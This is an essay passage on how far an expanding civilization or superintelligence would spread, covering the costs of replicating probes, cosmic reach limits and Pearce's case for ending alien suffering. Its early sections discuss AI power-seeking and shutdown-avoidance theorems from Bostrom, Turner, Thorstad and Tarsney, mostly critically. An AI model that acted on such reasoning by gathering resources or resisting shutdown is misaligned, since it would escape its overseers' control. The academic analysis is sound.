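where $U_r$ depends only on the state of region $r$. An agent with a local goal is one for which $U_r$ stays constant everywhere except at home. A "cheap lunch" is a way of operating in a region that returns all the resources put in, and sometimes more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, adding a feasible cheap lunch there to an optimal plan leaves the plan optimal. They also prove that if the extra resources would increase utility elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts something from the region.

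A small example shows why that "if" matters. In the model's toy universe, each region is a collection of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it values only the 1s at home, where there are 1,000 zeros to convert. It will scramble 1,000 ones in other regions to get the energy it needs. Once every bit at home is a 1, the agent can still take more energy, but it gains nothing by doing so, because nothing in this universe is uncertain and nobody attacks.

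Thorstad finds the theorems unsurprising, since he himself cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He adds that agents needn't make every trade that increases a simple sum, and that they might have bounded utilities, risk aversion or moral constraints. For a local goal, though, a bounded utility function isn't enough to stop an agent from gathering resources, as the broomstick, which has one, shows.

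### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's examples rest on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as resources and self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the inference from usefulness to pursuit is the hardest part to justify. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful doesn't show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish this last claim.

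Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about how many possible goals favour keeping options open. Under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could end up in, a position that leads to more states is at least as good as one that leads to fewer. Shutdown leads only to itself, so most agents with shuffled rewards avoid it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents should now go to Dreamland. So either agents are much easier to make safe than Turner and colleagues suggest, or counting goals in this way is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

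This criticism matters here because we already know what a civilization with a satisfied local goal wants. Learning that a randomly chosen agent would want more options therefore doesn't help much. But the bank example is less persuasive for lifeless star systems. Unlike robbing a bank, mining an uninhabited asteroid may harm nobody, so a scrupulous civilization could still do it unless it had some other reason to hold back, such as a wish to leave nature untouched.

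Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by choosing its utility function at random, and argues that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, which limits the thesis's predictive value. He thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence with no rivals and every star within its reach would come close to that description.

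In Tarsney's framework, the value of a position is the expected utility of the best prospect available from it. Adding options can't lower that value, but it doesn't raise it if the best possible prospect was already available at home.

### Removing the uncertainty and the danger

To separate the two routes to expansion, suppose a civilization knows for certain that its home is exactly as it wants and that nothing will ever threaten it. If its goal is local and bounded, it has no further use for distant resources. The broomstick can put down its bucket, and the small-region superintelligence doesn't need more resources to improve its plans or defend its region. But a civilization that wants no suffering anywhere still has a reason to travel if it knows that ten of its 1,000 stars have suffering, because making its home perfect and safe does nothing for those ten.

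If this civilization knew which ten stars had suffering, however, it could ignore the other 990. Uncertainty therefore plays a part in both kinds of expansion, but the broomstick is uncertain about its own cauldron and the civilization about the stars themselves.

The test works only if the local goal has a maximum. A civilization that wants ever better art on Earth would still have a use for distant resources, however safe and certain it was.

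Satisficing also affects the two kinds of goal differently. For the civilization with 1,000 stars and an all-or-nothing goal, the chance of success passes 95% only when five stars remain unvisited, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. Under a rule that allows stopping at 95%, the broomstick can stop almost immediately, but the civilization must still visit 995 stars. The civilization can't replace those visits with better equipment at home, whereas one looking for raw material can skip any star if another supplies the same amount.

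Some goals that sound universal are local by this test. If a civilization wants to confirm that no threat exists anywhere, but only to keep itself safe, it has no reason to look once it is out of danger. A ban on replicating probes is also local if the civilization wants it only to protect its home. Both goals would have universal scope if the civilization cared about what happened elsewhere regardless of its own safety, for example because a runaway probe might destroy someone else's world.

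### Where distant resources become worthless

The two routes also differ in the actual universe, at large enough distances. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a probe can reach some places from which no signal will ever get back. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, applies this to Bostrom's small-region superintelligence. Beyond the greatest distance from which a newly founded colony can still signal home, the return on further expansion is exactly zero. Calculations made there can never improve a plan at home. The colony can't help with defence either, because if light leaving the colony will never reach home, neither will an attacker who leaves from the same place at the same time.

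If a civilization expands at about 26% of the speed of light, half of the volume it finally occupies will lie beyond this limit. At speeds close to that of light, the share approaches seven-eighths. Olson concludes that a superintelligence with a purely local goal would presumably stop at the limit, since going further would use resources and bring no benefit. A civilization that wants to end suffering everywhere would not have this reason to stop, because its probes could relieve suffering beyond the limit even though nobody at home would ever learn of it.

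The civilization that launches the first probe may not be able to enforce a limit on expansion, though. Olson points out that this kind of expansion requires values to stay consistent across enormous times and distances. If the settlers of each galaxy found their own reasons to settle neighbouring galaxies, the expansion would continue past the limit, even if the original civilization had cared only about one planet.

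## What presence at every reachable star requires

Farther out than any colony that could still signal home lies a limit that no probe can cross. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates where it is. Light that left here at the Big Bang and travelled forever would get as far as galaxies that are now 62.9 billion light-years away. It would never get any farther, because the accelerating expansion carries more distant galaxies away faster than light can gain on them. Light has already covered 46.4 billion of those light-years in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. That leaves 16.5 billion for anything setting out today. (These are present distances, meaning how far away the galaxies are now, before space stretches further.)

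The reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. The reachable part fills about 4.5% of that volume, so astronomers can see many galaxies that no probe will ever reach.

The reachable universe is also shrinking. Its radius falls by about a light-year every year, putting an average of three more galaxies out of reach. Ord thinks a civilization has little reason to rush, since it would lose only one part in five billion of the total by waiting a year, and about 0.02% by waiting a million years. After a billion years it would have lost about 20%, and after 150 billion it could no longer leave the Local Group, our small cluster of about 55 galaxies.

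Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unidentified cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy with $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is $-1$ if the density is constant. If $w$ is between $-1$ and $-1/3$, the expansion still accelerates and a probe could reach only finitely many galaxies. If $w$ is above $-1/3$, a probe could keep reaching new galaxies forever.

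Several results from 2026 make the constant less certain. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars that suggests dark energy changes over time. The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. But the expansion still seems to be accelerating (Lea, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, 2026), so a finite reachable universe remains the best guess. If that guess is wrong, a civilization that wanted no suffering anywhere might never finish its work, even though its goal has a maximum.

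### Places that nothing can reach

A civilization with an additive goal can mostly ignore what lies outside the reachable universe. If $S_{\text{in}}$ is the total suffering in places it can affect and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the total everywhere else, then

$$V = -(S_{\text{in}} + S_{\text{out}}).$$

$S_{\text{out}}$ is the same whatever the civilization does, so it cancels in every comparison between plans. The maximum of zero may be unattainable, but ending one unit of suffering still adds one unit of value.

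An all-or-nothing goal is much more fragile. If the civilization with 1,000 stars can never visit another 1,000 like them, its chance of complete success is only about 0.00004 even after it has cleared every star within reach. The unreachable stars reduce the value of visiting all the reachable ones from almost a full unit to almost nothing. With the number of stars in the real universe, the chance would be far smaller, unless suffering is extraordinarily rare.

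Restating the goal as "no suffering anywhere we can reach" avoids this, but the reachable universe is shrinking, so a civilization could get closer to the goal by doing nothing. In 150 billion years, "anywhere we can reach" will mean only the Local Group. Fixing the region as everything that light leaving today could reach would include too much, because probes are slower than light and take time to build, and the outermost galaxies will be out of reach before the first launch. A workable version has to specify a launch date and a probe speed.

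Even then, the civilization with an all-or-nothing goal must meet its deadline. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. A civilization with an additive goal could make that trade, but not one whose goal fails if a single listed galaxy moves out of reach.

Arrival times cause a similar problem. Ord estimates that probes travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light would take about 30 billion years to get to half of the galaxies reachable at that speed, and about 100 billion to get to 99% of them. No probe could help anyone who suffers there before it arrives, so the restated goal also has to leave out whatever happens at each place before a probe could get there.

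Unreachable places can still matter. An event happening now more than 16.5 billion light-years away will never affect Earth, so a civilization concerned only with threats to its home can ignore it. But something launched from up to 33 billion light-years away could still enter the region that the civilization's probes can reach. A civilization trying to enforce a rule throughout that region might therefore face intruders from places it could never inspect.

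### Infinite totals

Nobody knows how large the whole universe is. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) remarks that a universe ending exactly at the edge of what we can see would be surprising, because that would put us at the centre. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate, at 99% confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part. If so, the reachable universe is at most about 0.6% of the whole, which may be infinite.

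In his work on infinite ethics, Bostrom worried about what an infinite universe would mean for views that add up all the good and bad in the world. If the universe contains infinite suffering, ending a finite amount of it leaves the total infinite. A civilization that cared only about the total would then have no reason to help anyone, even those nearby.

One reply is to compare plans place by place before adding anything up. Let $s_i$ be the suffering at place $i$ if the civilization stays at home, and $s_i'$ the suffering there if it sends probes. The benefit of sending them is

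$$\sum_i (s_i - s_i').$$

Every unreachable place contributes zero to this sum, since nothing the civilization does makes a difference there. If the reachable universe is finite, only finitely many terms remain, so the benefit is finite. The reply works well for an additive goal, but it depends on the cosmology, because with unlimited reach the sum could have infinitely many terms. It doesn't work for the all-or-nothing goal over the whole universe, because if each of infinitely many stars independently has a 1% chance of having suffering around it, the chance that all of them are free of it is zero.

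The philosopher David Pearce, who advocates abolishing suffering through biotechnology, considers the same problem in *Quantum Ethics?* (2008). He thinks missions to relieve suffering elsewhere in the Galaxy, and perhaps in our local supercluster, are possible in theory. But he also lists things that no mission could reach. Nobody can undo past suffering. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, animals also suffer in other branches of reality where no species ever develops the technology to stop it. There may also be other universes.

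Pearce sees that a person who takes all this seriously might give up, reasoning that infinite suffering would remain whatever anyone did. He replies that it isn't clear a physical infinity makes sense. Comparing plans place by place seems a better answer to this despair, since it doesn't require settling that question. His practical advice amounts to the restated goal. He recommends working on "the fragment of the cosmos accessible to beneficent intervention" and, once we are absolutely sure we can do nothing about suffering elsewhere, perhaps forgetting that it exists.

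### A probe to every galaxy

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the resources needed to send replicating probes to every galaxy within range. It aims to show that the Fermi paradox is worse than people think, because aliens could have come from millions of other galaxies as well as our own. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature already does, and to automate any task.

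Armstrong and Sandberg start with the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself on arrival. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. They allow 30 grams for a machine that can also move around an asteroid, extract materials and run an artificial intelligence. Their upper limit of 500 tons comes from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. That replicator would need 500 years to copy itself.

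The replicator has to stop when it arrives. A launcher at home provides the initial speed, so the probe carries only the fuel for braking. If $m_0$ is its mass at launch, $m_1$ its mass after braking and $v$ the speed it has to lose, the relativistic rocket equation gives

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{I}\right),$$

where $I$ is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. For a fission rocket, they put $I$ at 0.0397. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a launch mass about a million times the payload, or 31 tonnes for 30 grams. At 99% of the speed of light, the same rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter. They therefore pair fission with 50% of the speed of light, fusion with 80% and antimatter with 99%, and round the masses up. They also consider a one-kilogram probe with almost no fuel, which would rely on the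 expansion of the universe to slow it down and so suits only the most distant galaxies.

Some probes will hit dust on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre that could survive a grenade blast. The number of launches needed for one probe to arrive is $R = e^{dA\rho}$, where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous grains. The farthest trips at 99% of the speed of light need about 31 probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40 for every galaxy. At the lower speeds, two are enough.

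A coasting probe loses speed as space expands, which limits its range. A probe launched at 50% of the speed of light can travel 4 billion light-years, a range that contains about 116 million galaxies. At 80% the range is 7.6 billion light-years and contains about 762 million galaxies, and at 99% it is 13.3 billion light-years and contains about 4.13 billion.

The energy comes from a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, built from the material of Mercury. Starting with one square kilometre of panels and using the power from each new batch of collectors to mine more metal, machines could take the planet apart in 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that half of this becomes the probes' kinetic energy, so a sixth of the Sun's output of $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts goes into the launches. The fusion probes need $1.37 \times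 10^{30}$ joules in total, which the swarm would supply in about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass, 30 g replicator | Probes launched | Solar output needed, 30 g | Solar output needed, 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
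| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Expansion only | 99% | 1 kg | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

One probe successfully reaches each galaxy. It builds a launching system from local material and sends copies of itself to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of replicators reach nearly every star in the galaxy.

"Every galaxy" has a narrower meaning here than in Ord's paper. The fusion probes would cover only about a tenth of the volume of the reachable universe, and even the fastest probes would cover only about half. Stopping to accelerate again would extend the range, as Armstrong (2018) explains in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies. At Ord's density, the volume within range at 99% of the speed of light would hold about 9 billion galaxies instead of 4.13 billion.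 Leaving out faint galaxies makes little difference to a civilization looking for resources, but it could matter to one trying to end suffering, because somebody may be suffering in one of them.

### How far to trust the estimate

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the dust and the rocket efficiency their most vulnerable assumptions. The efficiency matters so much because it appears inside an exponential in the rocket equation. If the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, the launch mass would rise about 300-fold, to nearly 10,000 tonnes. Launching would still take only about six days of the Sun's output, so the conclusion holds, although the spacecraft would be very different from the original.

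Dust could do more damage. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the number of probes needed to reach each of the farthest galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would rise from 31 to $31^{10}$, or hundreds of trillions. Armstrong and Sandberg say that leaving the Local Group would become problematic. By their own formula, that seems too pessimistic for slower probes, since at most about a thousand would be needed per galaxy.

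The formula covers only grains large enough to destroy a probe in one collision, but later work suggests that probes face other dangers too. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) estimates that stopping the hydrogen nuclei that hit a craft at 99.5% of the speed of light would take at least 10 metres of titanium. According to *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018), the radiation could ruin the electronics of an unprotected gram-scale probe within hours, and its shield might have to weigh hundreds of grams or more. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) adds that there is no theory of what happens when a dust grain hits something at such speeds. All three papers concern the gas between stars, which is far denser than the gas between galaxies, so they don't directly refute the estimate. But a probe must cross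 some of that denser gas at both ends of its journey, and a 30-gram machine can carry little shielding.

Slower flights look much safer. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) finds that on a trip to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, gas would damage a quartz surface to a depth of only about a tenth of a millimetre, although dust would also leave craters. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, reports that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz should protect a spacecraft travelling at 5 to 10% of the speed of light from all but the largest grains.

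The launcher deserves at least as much suspicion as the dust. Armstrong and Sandberg write that it would be very surprising if none of the proposed designs could work. But a gun that accelerated a probe to 80% of the speed of light at a million times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 6 million kilometres long, about 16 times the distance to the Moon. A laser needs no barrel, but Bailer-Jones calculates that a 100-gigawatt laser would need an array of telescopes about a kilometre across to get a ten-gram sail to 8.5% of the speed of light. He considers even that small sail far beyond what anyone can build today, and the fusion probe is over a million times heavier.

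There are doubts about the replicator too. Armstrong says many people find the 30-gram figure ridiculous, though he can't tell whether they think it is too high or too low. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that a machine that has to mine every element it is made of could be quite large, and that copying errors might build up until the probes stop working. Errors could accumulate even with only two or three generations of launches, because a 30-gram machine that doubled its mass until it had produced half a Mercury's worth of collectors would go through about 80 doublings in each galaxy.

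Sending probes only to clusters or superclusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Armstrong also describes a way around the rocket equation, in which the probe fires its payload backwards so that the payload doesn't have to carry its own braking fuel. The six-hour figure is best read as an illustration of what known physics may allow. The conclusion that the energy is small on a cosmic scale is much safer, because it would hold even if the figure were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

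### What a modest civilization could afford

Six hours of the Sun's output is little energy for a civilization with a swarm of collectors around its star, but a civilization with modest wants might never have built one. The 30 billion comfortable people described by Kopparapu and colleagues would use at most about $10^{14}$ watts. Even if they devoted all of that power to the fusion launch, they would need nearly a billion years to supply the energy.

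Reaching only the Galaxy's stars takes much less energy, because the probes can travel more slowly. A 30-gram replicator that brakes from 10% of the speed of light with the same kind of fusion rocket weighs about 100 grams at launch. By Armstrong and Sandberg's method, sending one to each of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars would take about a fifth of a second of the Sun's output, or about a month of it for the 500-ton version. The lighter fleet would take as much energy as the 30 billion people use in about 7,000 years.

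This leaves out shielding. *Interstellar communication. VII* gives a rule of thumb that a craft at that speed needs a front shield about one centimetre thick, plus a millimetre for every parsec (3.3 light-years) it travels. That comes to a little over a centimetre for the nearest stars and 10 metres for a star 10,000 parsecs away. A long, thin probe could still carry the thicker shield, since a quartz rod 10 metres long with a cross-section of one square centimetre weighs under 3 kilograms, but launching the probe would take almost 30 times as much energy.

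So a modest civilization would do better to send a few probes to nearby stars. Descendants of those probes could then cover the longer distances in short hops, with a new shield for each hop. One launch would use about as much energy as a large power station produces in a day.

Some places would remain harder to reach than others. *Galactic Traversability* (2021) notes that the amount of dust varies widely between and within galaxies, and that dust tends to be more common where there are more heavy elements. A civilization with an additive goal could leave the dustiest regions until last, or skip them if its probes were more useful elsewhere, but one with an all-or-nothing goal could not skip any.

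### Four degrees of presence

The cost also depends on what the machines have to do when they get there. It helps to separate four degrees of involvement with a star system:

- **Observing from afar:** studying the system with telescopes, without sending anything.
- **Watching on site:** keeping instruments in the system.
- **Being able to intervene:** having machines there that can change what happens.
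- **Using the star's resources:** collecting a substantial share of its energy or material.

Observing a star from afar takes few resources, but it falls short of presence. A telescope shows a star 50,000 light-years away as it was 50,000 years ago, and it misses much that a nearby spacecraft could record. Bailer-Jones's examples include pictures of volcanoes and oceans, signs of vegetation, and measurements of particles and magnetic fields that nobody can make remotely.

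A spacecraft that flies past a star has only a few hours to observe. To stay, it must brake, and a rocket that provides both the acceleration and the braking needs the square of the mass ratio needed for acceleration alone, 10,000 instead of 100 in Bailer-Jones's example. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) traces the idea of stationing observers in other systems to a 1960 analysis by Ronald Bracewell. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) describes a later version in which probes wait in potentially habitable systems for signs of intelligent life.

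An observing probe that can replicate can also build the tools to intervene, so the two kinds of probe might take nearly the same resources to launch. They differ in how quickly they can act. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years just to turn mined material into working solar collectors, and a 30-gram machine starting from nothing could take decades to build anything powerful. If a few years' delay matters, the equipment has to be in place beforehand.

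Ending suffering requires being able to intervene wherever something suffers. A single inspection may be enough at a lifeless star, but a civilization that expected life to appear there later would have to leave an observer behind.

Enforcing a rule is more demanding, because someone could break it at any star at any time, and instructions from home would arrive far too late to stop them. The civilization needs machines in every system that can intervene for as long as the rule lasts. Armstrong and Sandberg give this job to what they call police probes.

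Confirming that no threat exists requires less. Telescopes might rule out a threat that gives off a lot of light or heat, but they probably couldn't detect a small machine buried in an asteroid, so most systems would need a visit and perhaps a permanent observer. The observer would only need to report what it found, not act on it.

None of these goals requires the resources of every star, but they may require those of a few. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the first probe to arrive in a galaxy needs enough power to send copies to all the other stars there. They think that collectors around one star, or smaller ones on planets in about a dozen systems, would supply it. In a galaxy the size of ours, that leaves more than 99.99999999% of the stars with only a small machine in orbit.

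## Ending suffering everywhere

David Pearce uses the term "cosmic rescue mission" for an expedition to relieve the suffering of beings on other worlds. He makes the case for one on his website, HedWeb, while answering an objection to *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), his manifesto for abolishing suffering in all sentient life, meaning every creature that can feel. The objection, which he credits to Tom Murcko, is that the manifesto would oblige humans to spread through the universe as fast as they practically could, yet somebody cleverer is probably out there already and better placed to do the job. Pearce accepts most of the first part and disputes the second. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

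1. Suffering is bad wherever it occurs.
2. Other worlds may hold beings that suffer and can't help themselves.
3. Some of those worlds are within reach.
4. An advanced enough civilization could relieve the suffering there.
5. So a civilization that is able to help should go.

The first premise is easy to accept, since hardly anyone thinks a burn hurts less because it happens far away. But a person could agree that distant suffering is bad and still deny any duty to travel to end it. Utilitarians can't take this position, because they count everyone's welfare equally. Pearce suspects that people who oppose only "unnecessary" suffering can't either, though he admits this is less clear, because it depends on what makes suffering necessary. A civilization that already wants suffering to end everywhere doesn't need persuading on this point, so for it the argument depends on the factual claims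 in the second, third and fourth premises, and on whether anything forbids it to interfere.

### Pearce's condition

Under Pearce's argument, ending suffering on Earth would "effectively discharge our ethical responsibilities" if we could be confident that nothing else within reach was alive, or that other worlds held only microbes with minimal feeling. People could then retreat into private bliss or take a happy version of Earth's life to other planets, but they would have no duty to leave. In a 2025 talk, *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, he asked whether people on a future Earth without suffering would have any responsibilities left, and again treated the answer as depending on whether Earth is a rare exception.

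Suppose two civilizations have abolished suffering at home, and both learn for certain that the rest of the reachable universe is lifeless and will stay that way if left alone. One consists of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness minus suffering. They will set out anyway, because they could turn the matter out there into happy minds. Pearce mentions the extreme version, a "utilitronium shockwave" that would turn everything it met into whatever produces the most happiness. The other civilization only wants suffering to end, so it can cancel its launches, which it had planned only because somebody out there might be suffering.

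In practice, it's very hard to earn the right to stay at home by looking. Suppose every star has the same small chance $f$ of having life. The chance of visiting $n$ stars and finding none is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}.$$

If $f$ were $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$, a civilization that inspected all 250 billion stars in the Galaxy would still have a 5% chance of finding no life beyond its own planet. The reachable universe has about $10^{22}$ stars, so the same $f$ implies about 120 billion living systems elsewhere. A well-tested theory of how life begins could settle the question with far less effort than a search, if it showed that the process was nearly impossible.

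### How likely is anyone to need rescuing?

Nobody has found life beyond Earth. Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026) lists the best candidates as of September 2026, including a possible sign of ancient life in a Martian rock and disputed chemistry on the planet K2-18b, 124 light-years away. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues asked astrobiologists about both in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*. Only 15.1% agreed that scientists had probably found ancient life in the rock, and only 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b.

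Astrobiologists are much more confident about the universe as a whole. In a 2024 survey by Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and his colleagues, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life probably exists somewhere else. The figures were 67.4% for complex life and 58.2% for intelligent life. But Vickers points out that a person can think life is very unlikely to start on any given world and still agree. If there are 100 billion billion habitable worlds, and life has a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of starting on each, we should expect about 100 worlds with life.

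Those 100 worlds would lend little support to Pearce's argument. If they were spread evenly through the observable universe, only four or five would be reachable, and Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes could reach, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them. A scientist could therefore agree with the survey's statement and still expect a rescue fleet to find nothing.

The best evidence for something more optimistic is how early life appeared on Earth. It's tempting to conclude that life starts easily, but there is a selection effect. If intelligence usually takes around 4 billion years to evolve and a planet stays habitable for little more than 5 billion, then only planets where life started early will have anyone on them to wonder about it. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, tries to allow for this. With his main figures, the odds that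 life starts quickly rather than slowly are at least

$$\frac{T}{2t},$$

where $T$ is the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere and $t$ is the time before the first evidence of life. He takes $T$ to be 5.3 billion years. Fossils of microbes put $t$ at 0.7 billion, which gives odds of about 4 to 1. A recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago reduces $t$ to 0.2 billion and raises the odds to 13 to 1.

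Kipping warns that the new date may be wrong and that planets like Earth may themselves be extremely rare. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that life's early start doesn't rule out the pessimistic possibilities. They argue that we should treat our own evidence as if it were the details of one inhabitant picked at random from a simulated universe. This avoids a bias in methods that consider only whether somebody with our exact memories exists. Those methods always favor crowded universes, because such a person has more chances to exist in them.

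Life also isn't enough, because microbes probably don't suffer. Complex life began on Earth about 535 million years ago, so for some 87% of the time since that common ancestor, a rescue mission would have found nobody to rescue. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts the missions partly for this reason. He expects most alien life to resemble bacteria or plants, and thinks that even intelligent aliens might lack the emotions we care about. (He also thinks that humans spreading through space would probably add more suffering than they relieved.)

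Pearce is more confident that alien animals would feel pain. He expects early life everywhere to need carbon and liquid water, and he argues that once creatures have nervous systems, pain and pleasure are an efficient way to guide their behavior. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* similarly predicts that natural selection on another planet would work through predation, starvation and parasites, as it does on Earth. But Pearce believes animals could function just as well without pain, guided by differences between good and even better feelings. If so, efficiency alone doesn't explain why alien animals would have evolved to feel pain. His argument also needs pain to be easier to evolve than that alternative. This may be true, but the only evidence comes from Earth.

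The second premise also says that these beings can't help themselves. In his answer to Murcko, Pearce says he thinks the best explanation for the lack of any sign of aliens is that there are no spacefaring civilizations within a few billion light-years, so "it's up to us". He could have added that animals have suffered on Earth for hundreds of millions of years without anyone arriving to stop it. But the lack of any sign of aliens could also mean that animals are rare. The case for a mission is strongest if evolution produces animals fairly often and technology almost never. If the difficult step comes earlier, such as between simple and complex cells, then humans are alone, but there are also no animals elsewhere to save.

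None of this gives a usable probability, but it seems hard to justify one so close to zero that a civilization could ignore $10^{22}$ stars, particularly if most of the expected suffering comes from the possibility that life starts easily and billions of worlds have animals. In that case, a civilization would learn a lot from its first few thousand visits to promising planets, and could reasonably make those before committing itself to the rest.

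### Recognizing suffering

Pearce envisages a shorter reach than Armstrong and Sandberg do, and expects a mission to take millions or tens of millions of years to cover one galaxy. Covering one galaxy is enough for the third premise if there are animals in ours. The fourth premise is harder to assess, because a probe must still work out whether anything is suffering where it arrives.

Telescopes won't show an agent trying to end suffering everywhere which planets have suffering on them. Even life is hard to identify from a distance, and *Wavelength Requirements for Life Detection via Reflected Light Spectroscopy of Rocky Exoplanets* (Cowing, 2026) notes that detecting oxygen or methane isn't sufficient evidence of it. An oxygen-rich atmosphere would reveal even less about whether the planet had animals that can suffer, such as something like a mouse.

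On the ground, a machine could watch how creatures behave. Schwitzgebel and Pober's *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* gives a reason to treat behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Copernicus and his successors found that Earth has no special position in the universe. If many species across the universe behave in sophisticated ways but only humans are conscious, humans have been implausibly lucky. So we should presume that such aliens are conscious unless we learn otherwise. In slides from a 2024 workshop, Pober and Schwitzgebel apply the argument to the alien equivalents of non-human animals, the creatures a rescue mission would mostly meet.

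The presumption doesn't extend to things designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, including many current AI systems. A probe would rarely encounter such imitations on a planet without technology, but it would have to deal with unfamiliar bodies. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft by the same philosophers, argues that consciousness can arise in many kinds of physical material, against critics who think it might require biology like ours. UC Riverside (2026) illustrates the variety with octopuses, insects and vertebrates, which process information differently despite having evolved on the same planet.

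These arguments concern consciousness, but a conscious animal isn't necessarily suffering. On Earth we recognize pain partly because other animals resemble us. They limp, guard wounds and avoid whatever hurt them, and we can compare their nerves with our own. An alien might do none of these things while in agony, or do all of them without feeling anything.

Pearce's own views make the difficulty worse. He thinks human space travel is unrealistic, so he would send AI instead. But he also believes digital computers can never be conscious, because he thinks they can't bind separate pieces of information into a single experience. The AI he sends would therefore be "digital zombies" with no experience of pain. He asks what the physical signature of suffering is and how such machines could tell the sentient from the insentient, but he offers no answer.

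The machines wouldn't need to feel pain to detect it, just as a smoke alarm can detect smoke without smelling it. They would need a reliable theory connecting physical processes with suffering. Before launch, people would have to develop that theory and test it on creatures whose reports or behaviour they could check. Nobody has such a theory yet, so the fourth premise has not been established.

### Whether rescuers may interfere

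People who think about contact with alien life usually assume the opposite, that visitors should leave it alone. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* discusses proposals to send microbes to other stars and assumes that missions must avoid contaminating a system that already has life. Much of this depends on the question Peters (2018) raises in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?* If a biosphere has value in itself, replacing its predators with contented grazers might destroy something valuable even if every animal in it were better off. The Institute for Futures Studies contrasts biocentrism, the view that life itself counts, with welfarism, the view that only the feelings of living beings count. Pearce's argument assumes something close to welfarism, so biocentrists could accept all his factual claims and still object to the mission.

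*Rescue and Recovery as a Theological Principle*, by Rappaport, Corbally and Campa, comes closer to Pearce's position. It extends the duty of rescue in the United Nations' law of the high seas to any intelligent, self-aware species in danger, but this leaves out most of the beings Pearce has in mind. Unlike a ship's crew in distress, alien animals also can't ask for help or refuse it.

Pearce replies that we don't require consent or complete knowledge in an emergency. A drowning toddler might become a tyrant's grandfather, but we pull him out anyway. Doctors and vets use anaesthetics despite the risks. He thinks refusing to act is as morally fraught as interfering, and compares those who do nothing to absentee landlords.

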